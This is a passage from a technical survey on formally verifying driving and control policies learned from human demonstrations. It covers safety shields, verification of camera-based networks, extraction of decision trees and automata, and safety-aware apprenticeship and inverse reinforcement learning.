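Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built a shield into a policy that definitely learned from people. The demonstrators were drivers in about 1,500 highD trajectories from a straight section of motorway. In adversarial imitation, the policy trains against a second network that tries to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The policy here also has a final layer that permits only safe accelerations. At each step, the layer does the following:

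1. It divides the possible forward and sideways accelerations into small boxes.
2. It tests a point in each box by asking whether the car could apply that acceleration and then escape by emergency braking or swerving, whatever the vehicles ahead do within their physical limits.
3. If the point is safe with enough margin, it declares the whole box safe, because a small change in acceleration can change the distances only by a limited amount.
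4. If the network's suggestion lies in an unsafe box, it moves the suggestion to the nearest safe one.

If no box is safe, the car carries out the escape manoeuvre it stored at the previous step. A car that starts with a safe option therefore keeps one for the whole planned period. This closed-loop guarantee covers the worst case but, as with any shield, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

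Step 3 can require a large margin, because the proof multiplies a change in acceleration by a factor that may grow exponentially with the number of steps. If disturbances grow by 10% per step, for example, the factor after 20 steps is about 13. For a point with a metre to spare, the proof would then cover only accelerations within about 0.07 m/s² of it.

In tests on recorded traffic, 11% to 13% of drives without the layer ended in a crash or off the road. Penalising collisions during training didn't help, with rates of 11% to 22%. With the layer, there were no crashes, but the policy became somewhat less human-like. Its average distance from the human driver's path over four seconds rose from about 0.45 m to about 0.6 m.

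Geiger and Straehle also prove that if a policy trains with the layer, its imitation error grows at most linearly with the length of the drive, but if engineers add the layer only after training, the error can grow with the square of that length. Training with the layer lets the policy learn to deal with the situations the layer creates. In the experiment, however, the two versions imitated about equally well.

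The guarantee ignores vehicles behind the car, and the researchers removed drives that began in an unsafe state. The surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the policy. These are reasonable choices for a first experiment, but on a real motorway the car would sometimes be in the kind of unsafe state that the researchers excluded, for instance just after another driver cuts in.

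In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) put the safety rule in the training loss instead. They trained a planner on one person's driving in an instrumented Toyota Prius, with large penalties for planned paths that left the lane or reached the car in front. In simulation, a planner trained only to imitate the driver drifted out of its lane after a few seconds. The planner trained with penalties stayed in its lane but still broke the safety limits in some test scenarios.

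This planner would be a good candidate for verification. It has only nine inputs, and its output is a smooth curve defined by a few control points. The curve always stays inside the smallest convex shape that contains those points. On a straight road, a one-step proof that the points stay in the lane would therefore cover the entire planned path, but Acerbo and colleagues didn't attempt such a proof.

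### What is the set of all images of a foggy road?

Every property so far has concerned distances, speeds or lists of vehicles, which engineers can bound with inequalities. To verify a network that steers from a camera image, engineers must instead define a set of images. Even a small colour image of 84 by 28 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, and no known formula separates the values that show a foggy road from those that don't.

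The simplest set of images to define lets each pixel vary independently within a range. If the ranges are wide enough to include both a clear image and a foggy one, the set also includes images in which each pixel is randomly clear or foggy. No camera produces such images, but the network might steer wildly on them, and the proof would then fail for a reason unrelated to fog. If the ranges are narrow, the proof covers only tiny changes to one photograph.

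Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, had difficulty even with narrow ranges. They placed a small robot car at different points on a Lego track and took 385 photographs, each with a label marking the centre of the path. The network, which had 234,136 parameters, learned from these labels instead of recorded driving. The one-step property required that slight changes to any or all pixels of a given photograph barely move the predicted centre.

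They didn't obtain a proof. Two tools couldn't handle the network's operations, another returned an error and a fourth was inconclusive. α,β-CROWN would have needed modification because the network outputs coordinates, not a class. NNV, a Matlab toolbox, computed bounds. When each pixel could change by less than one grey level, it placed the path's centre between 9 and 107 on a horizontal scale of 112 pixels. With changes ten times larger, the bounds covered the entire image. Adding the property to the training loss made the network satisfy it more often in tests but didn't tighten the bounds.

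Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive, but the bounds could also come from the tool's approximations. The technical obstacles may matter less now, since tools in the 2026 competition verified a far larger image classifier. The researchers' other lesson still applies. They could state the property only around photographs they already had, so even a successful proof would not have covered new ones.

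*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states properties over whole regions of inputs to a combined network, for example that the controller "always predicts a *RIGHT* turn if the input image indicates a *RIGHT* turn". Someone still has to establish which region contains the images that indicate a right turn.

### Blending a clear image with a foggy one

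Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, chose a much smaller set that a verifier can handle. In the driving simulator CARLA, they captured the same view in clear weather and in fog, then blended the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The only unknown is the strength $s$. They did the same for night and for a low sun that put the road in shadow.

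The researchers had first tried a physical formula for fog. Its images resembled the simulator's fog, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the simulator's images. Pairs of real photographs didn't work either, because the two photographs came from separate drives and differed in more than the weather. Rain was unsuitable because it changes randomly from moment to moment. Blending a clear image with a foggy one avoids these problems, but a 40% blend may not look like real fog at 40% density. The set also covers only views that the researchers had captured.

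The demonstrator was a pure-pursuit controller, an algorithm that steers towards a point further along the route. A large network learned from it by behaviour cloning and DAgger, and smaller networks then learned from the large one. The four verified networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, far more than the motorway predictor. They control only the steering, and the speed is fixed at 20 mph. There are two networks for each of two roads, one trained in clear weather and the other in all four conditions.

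At each of many points along the road, the verifier bounds how far any blend can shift the steering from its value in the clear image. This is a sound one-step result. The researchers then average the shifts over the lap and compare the average with a limit that represents leaving the lane. If a car at speed $v$ with wheelbase $L$ holds a small steering error $\Delta\delta$ for $T$ seconds, it moves sideways by

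$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

The car has 0.67 m to spare on each side. With $T = 1.85$ seconds, the largest tolerable error is 0.84°. The researchers fitted $T$ to laps on the motorway rather than deriving it from the car or the network. They then used the same value on the second road, an urban arterial.

On the motorway, all six informative verdicts matched how the networks drove, as one would hope, since $T$ came from that road. On the arterial, the three verdicts on the clear-weather network also matched. It left its lane in fog, at night and in low sun, and the verifier did not certify it in any of these conditions. The network trained in all conditions stayed in its lane every time, but the verifier's verdicts on it were stranger.

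| Condition on the arterial | Largest distance from the lane centre | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.30 m | Not certified |
| Fog | 0.59 m | Not certified |
| Low sun | 0.67 m | Certified |

The certified drive used the entire 0.67 m margin, while the safest drive didn't get a certificate. One reason is that the method measures only the shift from clear-weather steering, so the certificate doesn't count the 0.40 m that this network already strayed from the centre in clear weather. The verifier also allowed the strength to change freely from point to point, with every change pushing the car the same way. It did not certify the night and fog cases because such patterns exceed the limit by about 20%, although no constant strength does.

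Ghalan and colleagues report that the method found failures between the conditions they had tested. For the clear-weather network on the arterial, the average shift was 0.69 of the limit in full fog but 1.01 at 41% strength. In low sun, the average shift was 0.37 of the limit at full strength but 1.87 at 60%. These failures don't explain why the car left its lane at full strength, where the average shift was within the limit. Nobody has yet driven the network at the intermediate strengths.

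The averaging is probably part of the problem. It runs over 133 points, so a strong pull to the left in one corner can cancel a pull to the right in another. The points lie about 14 m apart, and by the researchers' formula a large enough error can push the car out of its lane within 17 m. Ghalan and colleagues had tried judging each network by its worst single point, but this rejected networks that drove well. The steering bounds are proven for the blended images, but the claim that the car stays in its lane is a prediction based on those bounds, and on the arterial it was wrong or uninformative in several cases.

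Testing complete drives in a simulator avoids both the image set and the step from steering to position. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) does this with camera-based networks in CARLA. The networks learned to avoid an obstacle from human demonstrations and to drive a roundabout from the simulator's autopilot. The resulting closed-loop guarantee is statistical. Estimating the probability of a safe drive to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs, whatever the size of the network.

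All the training images showed clear weather at noon. One of the networks drove the roundabout perfectly in those conditions. Its estimated probability of staying safe in varied weather was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with rain included. The 0.58 figure depends on how often the testers included rain.

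## Can readable rules be extracted from demonstrations and verified instead?

Many of these obstacles come from the size and opacity of neural networks, so some researchers train simpler kinds of policies. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the gap under 40 m?", until it reaches an action. An automaton has a set of modes, such as "closing in" and "falling back", and rules for switching between them. A short program can also contain loops and arithmetic. A person can read any of these if it is small enough.

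Decision trees also suit verification tools. Each question in an ordinary decision tree compares one quantity with a threshold, so the tree divides all possible situations into boxes and takes one fixed action in each. A tool that computes reachable sets can split its current set along the edges of the boxes and move each piece forward under a known action. With a neural network, the tool would have to approximate the action at every step.

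### From motorway recordings to an automaton

Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019), in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, applied this idea to car following. They call the result the first formally verified cruise controller learned from data. The learning method, MOHA (multi-mode hybrid automaton), turns recordings of human motorway drivers into a controller in four steps:

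1. At each moment, the recording gives the gap, the difference in speed and the follower's own speed. A clustering algorithm finds ten typical combinations, and each moment gets the letter of the nearest one, from a to j. A drive becomes a string of letters with the time between them.
2. A second algorithm looks for a timed automaton that accounts for these strings. It consists of states and transitions, and each transition depends on the next letter and on how much time has passed. Harsh and moderate braking can therefore lead to different states.
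3. States that belong to similar sequences form a block, and each block becomes one mode of the controller.
4. For each mode, an optimiser fits a linear control law to the recorded driving.

The control law has the form

$$\dot v_f = C_1\,(v_l - v_f) + C_2\,(\Delta x - \alpha - \beta v_f)$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the follower and leader and $\Delta x$ is the gap. The first term reacts to the difference in speed. The second reacts to the difference between the actual gap and the one the driver wants, which is $\alpha + \beta v_f$.

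The researchers verified the automaton with SpaceEx, which computes reachable sets for systems with several modes and linear equations. The rule "choose the nearest cluster centre" looks nonlinear because it compares squared distances. But for two centres $m_i$ and $m_j$, the squared terms in $x$ cancel:

$$\lVert x-m_i\rVert^2 \le \lVert x-m_j\rVert^2 \iff 2\,(m_j-m_i)\cdot x \le \lVert m_j\rVert^2-\lVert m_i\rVert^2$$

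The translation into linear inequalities is therefore exact. The recordings don't contain every event in every state, so the translator adds the missing transitions and has them return to the initial state. The finished SpaceEx model has about 1,500 lines, which is long for a controller meant to be easy to read.

### Why the learned controller can collide

In the motorway test, both cars start 150 m apart at speeds between 22 and 33 m/s. The lead car can vary its braking freely up to 4 m/s², but never drops below 22 m/s. Lin and colleagues report that the purely learned controller is not collision-free.

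SpaceEx over-approximates, so a failed proof could be a false alarm. Here a hand calculation confirms the danger, at least for the single-mode version. Its printed constants are $C_1 = 0.0425$, $C_2 = 0.0051$, $\alpha = 22.37$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the leader drives at a steady 22 m/s and the follower approaches at 33 m/s, its top speed. Under this law, the follower doesn't brake until the gap is down to 117 m. It then brakes at less than 0.5 m/s² throughout and hits the leader about 15 seconds later, still going 8 m/s faster. Steady braking at just over 0.5 m/s² from the same point would have prevented the crash.

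The researchers' explanation is that the training data contain no collisions or near-collisions, and so no emergency braking. Even in the worst case they consider, with the follower at 33 m/s and the leader stationary, they calculate that the law brakes at only 1.68 m/s², although the car can manage 4. (The printed $\beta$ gives 1.53 m/s². A value of 1 gives 1.68, so 0.1 is probably a misprint. With $\beta = 1$, the follower in the example still crashes, at about 6 m/s.)

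The law never brakes hard because the demonstrations contain no emergencies. But it also fails when catching up with a slower car from 150 m away, which is not an emergency. It was probably learned mostly from drivers who were already following another car at a moderate distance, and a linear formula extends their gentle corrections to situations where they are too weak.

### What the braking rule proves

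Lin and colleagues then added a rule based on time headway, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current position. The car brakes if the headway falls below a limit, such as the two seconds usually recommended on motorways. SpaceEx proved the controller with this rule collision-free in the motorway test and in a city version.

The motorway result is easy to check. At 33 m/s, a two-second rule takes effect at a gap of 66 m. The leader never drives slower than 22 m/s, so the follower has to slow by at most 11 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² shortens the gap by $11^2/(2 \times 4) \approx 15$ m.

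That large margin depends on the leader's minimum speed. If the car ahead is stopped at the end of a traffic jam, the follower needs 136 m to stop but has only 66 m, so it crashes at about 24 m/s. In the city version, the leader can slow to 3 m/s and the follower can drive at 22 m/s. Matching the leader's speed can then use up 45 m of the gap, one metre more than a two-second headway provides, so the city proof must rely on a slightly longer headway.

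A second rule, based on braking distance, does cover a stationary leader. Under this rule, a follower driving at 33 m/s starts braking 136 m from the leader. The researchers advise against the rule because such long gaps make the car follow badly and cause traffic jams.

SpaceEx also showed that the headway rule keeps a follower that accelerates and brakes at random within its physical limits safe. This follower can do anything that any controller could do within those limits, so the rule is a shield that would protect a neural network just as well.

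The automaton improves the imitation. The researchers simulated each controller following lead vehicles from NGSIM, a collection of American traffic recordings, and compared its driving with that of the human followers. The table gives the mean squared error over whole trajectories, so lower numbers mean more human-like driving.

| Controller | Error without the rule | Error with the rule |
|---|---|---|
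| Automaton with several modes | 0.1083 | 0.1037 |
| Automaton with one mode | 0.1124 | 0.1089 |
| Conventional feedback controller | 0.1387 | 0.1391 |
| Neural network | 0.3451 | 0.2411 |

The rule made the automaton slightly more human-like, perhaps because people also brake when they get too close. The rule also made the ride jerkier, though it was still smoother than when humans drove.

Without the rule, the neural network's error is only 29% higher than the automaton's when predicting a single step, but more than three times the automaton's over whole trajectories, because small errors compound. The comparison probably overstates the automaton's advantage, since the network used default settings. A better network with the same rule might drive more like a person and would be just as safe.

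### VIPER: copying a network into a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that copies a neural network already trained on the task into a decision tree. VIPER follows DAgger, using the network as a demonstrator it can query, but in each round it fits the new tree to a sample of all the recorded states, favoring those where a mistake would have serious consequences. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

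The weight of a state $s$ in this draw is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the demonstrator expects from $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ first and then continues as usual. On an empty road, the worst choice between braking and accelerating might cost 1 point. Just behind a braking lorry, it might cost 100, so VIPER would draw that state 100 times as often. A small tree can't copy everything, and this weighting makes it spend its few questions where they matter most.

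In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. Both trees received positions and speeds instead of the screen image. DAgger's bound uses the most reward that a mistake could lose, and the theory behind VIPER's weighting replaces this with the reward that mistakes actually lose in the states that the copy visits. But the theorem holds only for convex training losses, which decision trees don't have, so the guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER itself.

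Bastani and colleagues proved several properties of the resulting trees. One 31-node tree scored perfectly in 50 test games of a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. To show that it never loses, the researchers tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. A solver instead found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. Either adding one question at the top of the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed this, and in both cases the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Making such a small, deliberate repair to a neural network would be much harder.

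The result for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, was weaker. A tree with a single question kept the pole up for all 200 steps in tests, but the proof covers only the first ten and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove that the pole settles upright, but neither the tree nor the network it had copied was stable. They got a tree with a stability proof only after switching the demonstrator to an optimising controller.

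A human demonstrator can't supply $Q$. For networks without a value function, VIPER replaces $Q$ with the logarithm of the probability that the network takes each action. One could try to estimate these probabilities from many drivers, giving a high weight to situations in which almost nobody accelerates. But the estimates would be least reliable for the actions people almost never take, and those actions determine the weight. Like DAgger, VIPER also needs the expert's answers for new situations, which recordings of drivers can't provide.

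### How well do the trees hold up?

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extended the cart-pole check from 10 steps to as many as 200. They trained new trees with VIPER and selected three that scored almost perfectly. All three passed the 10-step check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps, and two had real failures. One of those two dropped the pole or left the track from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

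They also propose a way to repair unsafe trees. Their verifier traces each violation back to earlier states, and half of the further training starts from those states. For trees that had learned cart-pole by reinforcement learning, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 64 to at least 93. The verifier ran out of memory in most runs, so no tree was proven safe for all 200 steps. In an easier task with two state variables, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, the method produced a fully proven policy in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the same loop without counterexamples. The repair needs a reward to train on, so engineers would have to write or infer one for a tree copied from human drivers.

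Imitation can also waste a small tree's capacity. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the tree is trained to copy its teacher even in states it never reaches. They instead use mixed-integer programming to search directly for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward. Trees with seven questions were nearly optimal in 8 of their 13 tasks. This approach is better when the reward and the environment are known, but in that case demonstrations aren't needed.

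Ordinary trees are also bad at expressing rules that combine several quantities. "Brake if the gap is less than two seconds" compares the gap with the speed, so its boundary is a slanted line, which an ordinary tree can only approximate with a staircase. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) uses slanted boundaries to choose between several small trees. In a grid where the right action depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on, VIPER's tree grew from 9 to 21 nodes as the grid expanded from 5 to 10 cells a side, while MoËT's stayed at three. A solver can still verify the result, since the boundaries are linear.

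### Programs from demonstrations

Programs can express more than decision trees can. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues note in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) that a decision tree can't on its own represent repetition, such as "keep moving until the path is blocked". They learn programs with loops from a reward. *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations* (2023) learns programs from noisy, unlabeled recordings, which are closer to human driving data.

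Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the programs. *RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a single visual demonstration by a person. The agents infer a testable description of the task, a set of basic robot actions and an environment for trying out code, then write and refine a robot program. The program describes how objects should move relative to each other instead of copying the person's exact motion, so that it can work in new scenes. RAPID "verifies" a program by running it, which is testing rather than formal verification.

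*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to explain an agent's observed behaviour with short Python programs. The model is prompted to assume that the agent switches between a few internal states and acts deterministically, even if it doesn't, and a noise model accounts for behaviour that doesn't fit. Several programs can fit the same behaviour, so the method produces many candidates. An engineer using them for control would have to choose one to run before a safety proof could be meaningful. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports 8,246 distinct programs, written by language models, that reproduce people's wrong answers to visual puzzles.

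For driving, *ADRD* (2025) has a language model write the rules as a decision tree in code. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) criticises earlier methods for letting the language model guess the numbers in such rules, and adds a numerical optimiser to tune them. A plausible guess isn't good enough in the city version of the cruise controller, where one metre of braking distance determines whether a two-second headway is safe.

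In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model writes the weights of a small neural network policy directly from a description of the task. A model checker called Storm then computes the exact probability that the policy meets its requirement in a model of the environment. The first attempt reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs across three environments.

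These policies didn't use demonstrations. A language model has been trained on text about driving rules, so it might add a sensible emergency rule that no recorded driver needed. This would fill the gap that made the learned cruise controller unsafe, but the rule would come from the language model's training, not from the human expert. The parts needed for a verified program based on human driving data now exist, but none of these projects combines them all.

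### Does a proof about the rules cover the network?

The main objection to extracting rules from a network is that the proof covers only the rules. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) say in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that a proof about the simpler program doesn't carry over to the network, which may do things the program doesn't capture. Failures may not carry over either. In the simplified Pong game, the counterexample for the tree didn't affect the original network, but Bastani and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network has other failures.

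Even a tree that usually agrees with the network can differ from it at some point in a long episode. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the networks of a team of simulated drones into trees that chose the same action 97.9% of the time. If disagreements are independent, the chance of at least one for a single drone in an episode, which can last 200 steps, is $1 - 0.979^{200}$, or about 99%. After a disagreement, a proof about the tree no longer determines what the network will do. The general bound from imitation theory, steps times error rate, gives $200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$, which is above 1 and so places no limit on the probability.

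The model checker calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, below the limit of 1%. To connect this with the networks, Farooq and Iqbal simulated the networks and found that the results differed from those for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is useful evidence, but it is a statistical guarantee from simulation, which they could have obtained without the trees.

Even the result for the trees is not a proof, because the model checker used estimates of how the surrounding drones behave. The paper calculates that errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points for a team of seven. It claims the total would still be below 1%, but the added error alone could exceed that.

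The simplest answer to the objection is to run the rules and discard the network. In the cruise controller, the automaton that SpaceEx checked also does the driving, so the proof doesn't depend on how closely it resembles the human drivers. This approach reduces performance on harder tasks. To make a simulated two-legged robot run, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, which is too large for anyone to read, and it still scored about 4% less than the network.

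Zhu and colleagues keep both. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, their method extracts a one-line program from the network:

$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

Here $\eta$ is the angle, $\omega$ the speed at which it changes and $a$ the control action. A solver then finds a barrier function for the program, which marks off a safe set. The program serves as a shield, taking over whenever the network's action would lead out of that set. In the pendulum simulations, the program never intervened.

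Another option is to bound the difference between the network and the rules. Suppose a tool proves that a car-following network's acceleration never differs from the rule's by more than 0.2 m/s² in any state the car could reach. If the rule is provably safe even with a disturbance of that size, the network is safe too. This still requires verifying the network, but only for one-step properties. The bound has to hold in every reachable state, so a small average difference isn't enough.

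An extracted tree can even match its network exactly. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert small ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions into trees that make the same choice for every input. The algorithm adds a question wherever a neuron could be either active or inactive, or where more than one action could still be chosen, and it skips combinations of answers that can't occur. A proof about the tree's choices therefore also holds for the network, so the network can stay in use.

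Each conversion took less than a minute, and the trees made verification up to 21 times faster for the car in the valley and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. Given all the steps at once, the solver still couldn't verify more than ten steps of cart-pole within almost 17 hours, with either the networks or the trees. The trees can also become very large, because their worst-case size grows as a power of the network's width, and the exponent increases with the number of inputs. This is manageable for the four inputs in car following, but the motorway predictor's 84 inputs would probably be far too many. The exact trees are also hard to read, since each question combines all the inputs.

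## What can be proved when the goal itself is inferred from demonstrations?

A goal inferred by inverse reinforcement learning may still apply in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The cruise controller that was trained on motorway drivers never braked hard, but if an inferred reward included the drivers' dislike of collisions, a policy optimised for it would brake hard when necessary. This argument depends on the inferred reward being accurate, unless somebody verifies the policy separately.

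### Matching features instead of actions

Abbeel and Ng's method, apprenticeship learning, again treats the expert's reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w^\top f(s)$. The features $f$ are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $w$ are unknown, with $\lVert w\rVert \le 1$. Each policy $\pi$ has a list of expected features:

$$\mu_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t f(s_t)\right]$$

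The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later moments less weight. If one feature equals 1 whenever the gap is under a second, its entry in $\mu_\pi$ is the discounted time that the policy spends tailgating. The policy's total expected reward is $w^\top \mu_\pi$, so if its features lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's features $\mu_E$,

$$\left|w^\top \mu_E - w^\top \mu_\pi\right| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \mu_E - \mu_\pi\rVert \le \epsilon$$

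The policy then scores almost as well as the expert whatever the true weights are, and nobody has to find them.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. At each step, it looks for the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is at most $\epsilon$. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the weights to a classifier that separates the expert from the candidates. The comparison is useful because the weights don't have to be what the expert wants.

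The guarantee concerns the policy's average score relative to the expert's. It does not cover dangers that the features leave out, and if the expert tailgates, a policy that also tailgates can still meet it.

### Why many rewards explain the same driving

Besides the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour, an infinite number of more sensible rewards fit the same demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave the ranking of all policies intact. Multiplying it by a positive number is one. Another is potential shaping, which picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds

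$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole drive, these additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the start. The remaining possibility is to shift reward between the outcomes of an action without changing their average. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of these changes.

This kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Rewards that share a best policy but rank the others differently are more dangerous. Suppose drivers on a country road always stay in their lane. One reward gives 10 points for the lane, 9 for the grass verge and 0 for the oncoming lane, and another swaps the last two scores. Both fit the recordings perfectly, but when a fallen tree blocks the lane, the best way around is over the verge under the first reward and through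 the oncoming lane under the second.

### Ten thousand safe demonstrations and an unsafe policy

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) shows how badly feature matching can go wrong. An agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. At each step it can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, but 20% of the time it moves at random. Some cells are unsafe. The features measure how far the agent is from the four cells with the highest or lowest rewards.

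Zhou and Li gave the learner 10,000 demonstrations from an expert that followed the best policy for the true reward. All of them reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The expert's policy entered an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%, and the learned policy did so with probability 82.6%. The inferred reward was high at the goal but almost the same for unsafe cells as for their neighbours, so the learned policy went straight through them.

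An expert with a failure rate of 24.6% would almost never produce such data. The chance of ten safe runs in a row is about 6%, and the chance of 10,000 is about $10^{-1226}$. Collecting that many safe runs would have taken about 13,300 attempts, with the 3,300 failures discarded. So the demonstrations were in effect selected for success. Zhou and Li consider this realistic, since people tend to demonstrate how a task works and not how it fails. But the selection removed the only runs that entered the unsafe cells, so the learner tried to match the expert's averages over safe runs only.

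Unselected demonstrations wouldn't have been enough either, because a perfect match would reproduce the expert's 24.6%, which exceeds a 20% limit. The match in their experiments is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 10$, the learned policy could take about ten steps per run in unsafe cells when the expert took none, even if a feature counted those steps directly.

### A model checker in the learning loop

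Zhou and Li's remedy is to write the safety requirement down and check every candidate policy against it. The requirement is a formula in a probabilistic temporal logic:

$$P_{\le p^*}\big[\,\textit{true}\;\mathsf{U}^{\le 64}\;\textit{unsafe}\,\big]$$

It means the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most $p^*$. A probabilistic model checker can compute this probability by working backwards. With no steps left, it is 1 in an unsafe cell and 0 elsewhere. With $k$ steps left, the probability for a safe cell is the average of its successors' probabilities with $k-1$ steps left, weighted by how likely the policy is to move to each.

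One bad run can't refute a claim about probability, so a counterexample here is a set of runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. If three runs into unsafe cells have probabilities of 9%, 7% and 5%, together they refute a limit of 20%. The learner treats these runs as demonstrations of what to avoid. It now chooses weights that separate the expert from the candidates and also separate the safe candidates from the counterexamples:

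$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert \le 1}\;\min_{\pi,\,\tilde\pi,\,c}\; w^\top\big(k\,(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)\,(\mu_{\tilde\pi} - \mu_{c})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ range over the policies that have passed so far, and $c$ over the counterexamples. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary feature matching. Each time a policy fails, the algorithm lowers $k$, which gives more weight to avoiding the counterexamples. When a policy passes, the current value of $k$ becomes the new lower bound, and $k$ is then reset to 1.

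The loop has to start from a policy that already satisfies the formula. It then always returns a policy that satisfies the formula and whose features are at least as close to the expert's as the starting policy's. In the worst case, it returns the starting policy, which in the grid might never leave the first cell. In practice the loop did much better. With a limit of 20%, it found a policy with a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell, and with a limit of 5%, it found one with a 4.2% chance.

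Zhou and Li also tried the cart-pole task over at most 200 steps. They called a state unsafe if the pole leaned at least 20° to one side while the cart was at least 0.3 units off centre on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations were again free of violations.

| Policy | Probability of violation | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Loop with 30% limit | 17.2% | 121 |
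| Loop with 10% limit | 7.2% | 136 |
| Loop with 5% limit | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole drop immediately so that the cart never has to leave the centre. This policy satisfies the formula perfectly but is useless, so the loop still needs the demonstrations.

The proof assumes a finite model with known transition probabilities. For cart-pole, Zhou and Li estimated that model from sampled runs, so the violation probabilities in the table hold for the estimated model. The paper doesn't report how often the policies broke the rule in the simulator. Larger models also take longer to process. One round took about 1.4 seconds for a grid with 64 states and 57 seconds for one with 4,096. Car following has three independent quantities (the gap and two speeds), and dividing each into 100 levels would give a million states. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent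 Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) extends the loop to several agents, which multiplies the number of states again.

Finally, somebody has to supply the features and the safety formula. The demonstrations provide the goal, but the requirement still comes from a person.

### Inferring the limits from several drivers

Some methods also infer the safety requirement. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the demonstrator's cost function and the system's dynamics are known. When the demonstrator passes up a lower-cost route, the method infers that a constraint ruled it out. It samples such routes, treats them as unsafe, and uses them to identify a region that is guaranteed to be off limits.

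The costs of a human driver are rarely known, and they differ from one driver to the next. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, therefore assume only that all demonstrators respect the same unknown limits while pursuing different unknown goals. Each limit has the form $\phi^\top \mu_\pi \le \xi$, a cap on some weighted sum of expected features. If every demonstrator $i$ satisfies it, so does any policy whose features are a weighted average of theirs, because

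$$\phi^\top \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mu_i = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi^\top \mu_i \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, \xi = \xi$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose one driver spends 2% of the time speeding and 6% too close to the car ahead, and another spends 8% and 1%. If both are within the limits, a policy with 5% and 3.5% is too. The method would reject a policy with 2% and 1%, although it looks better than both drivers, because it makes no assumption about which direction is safe. Lindner and his co-authors prove that this set of averages is the largest one that is safe under all limits consistent with the demonstrations.

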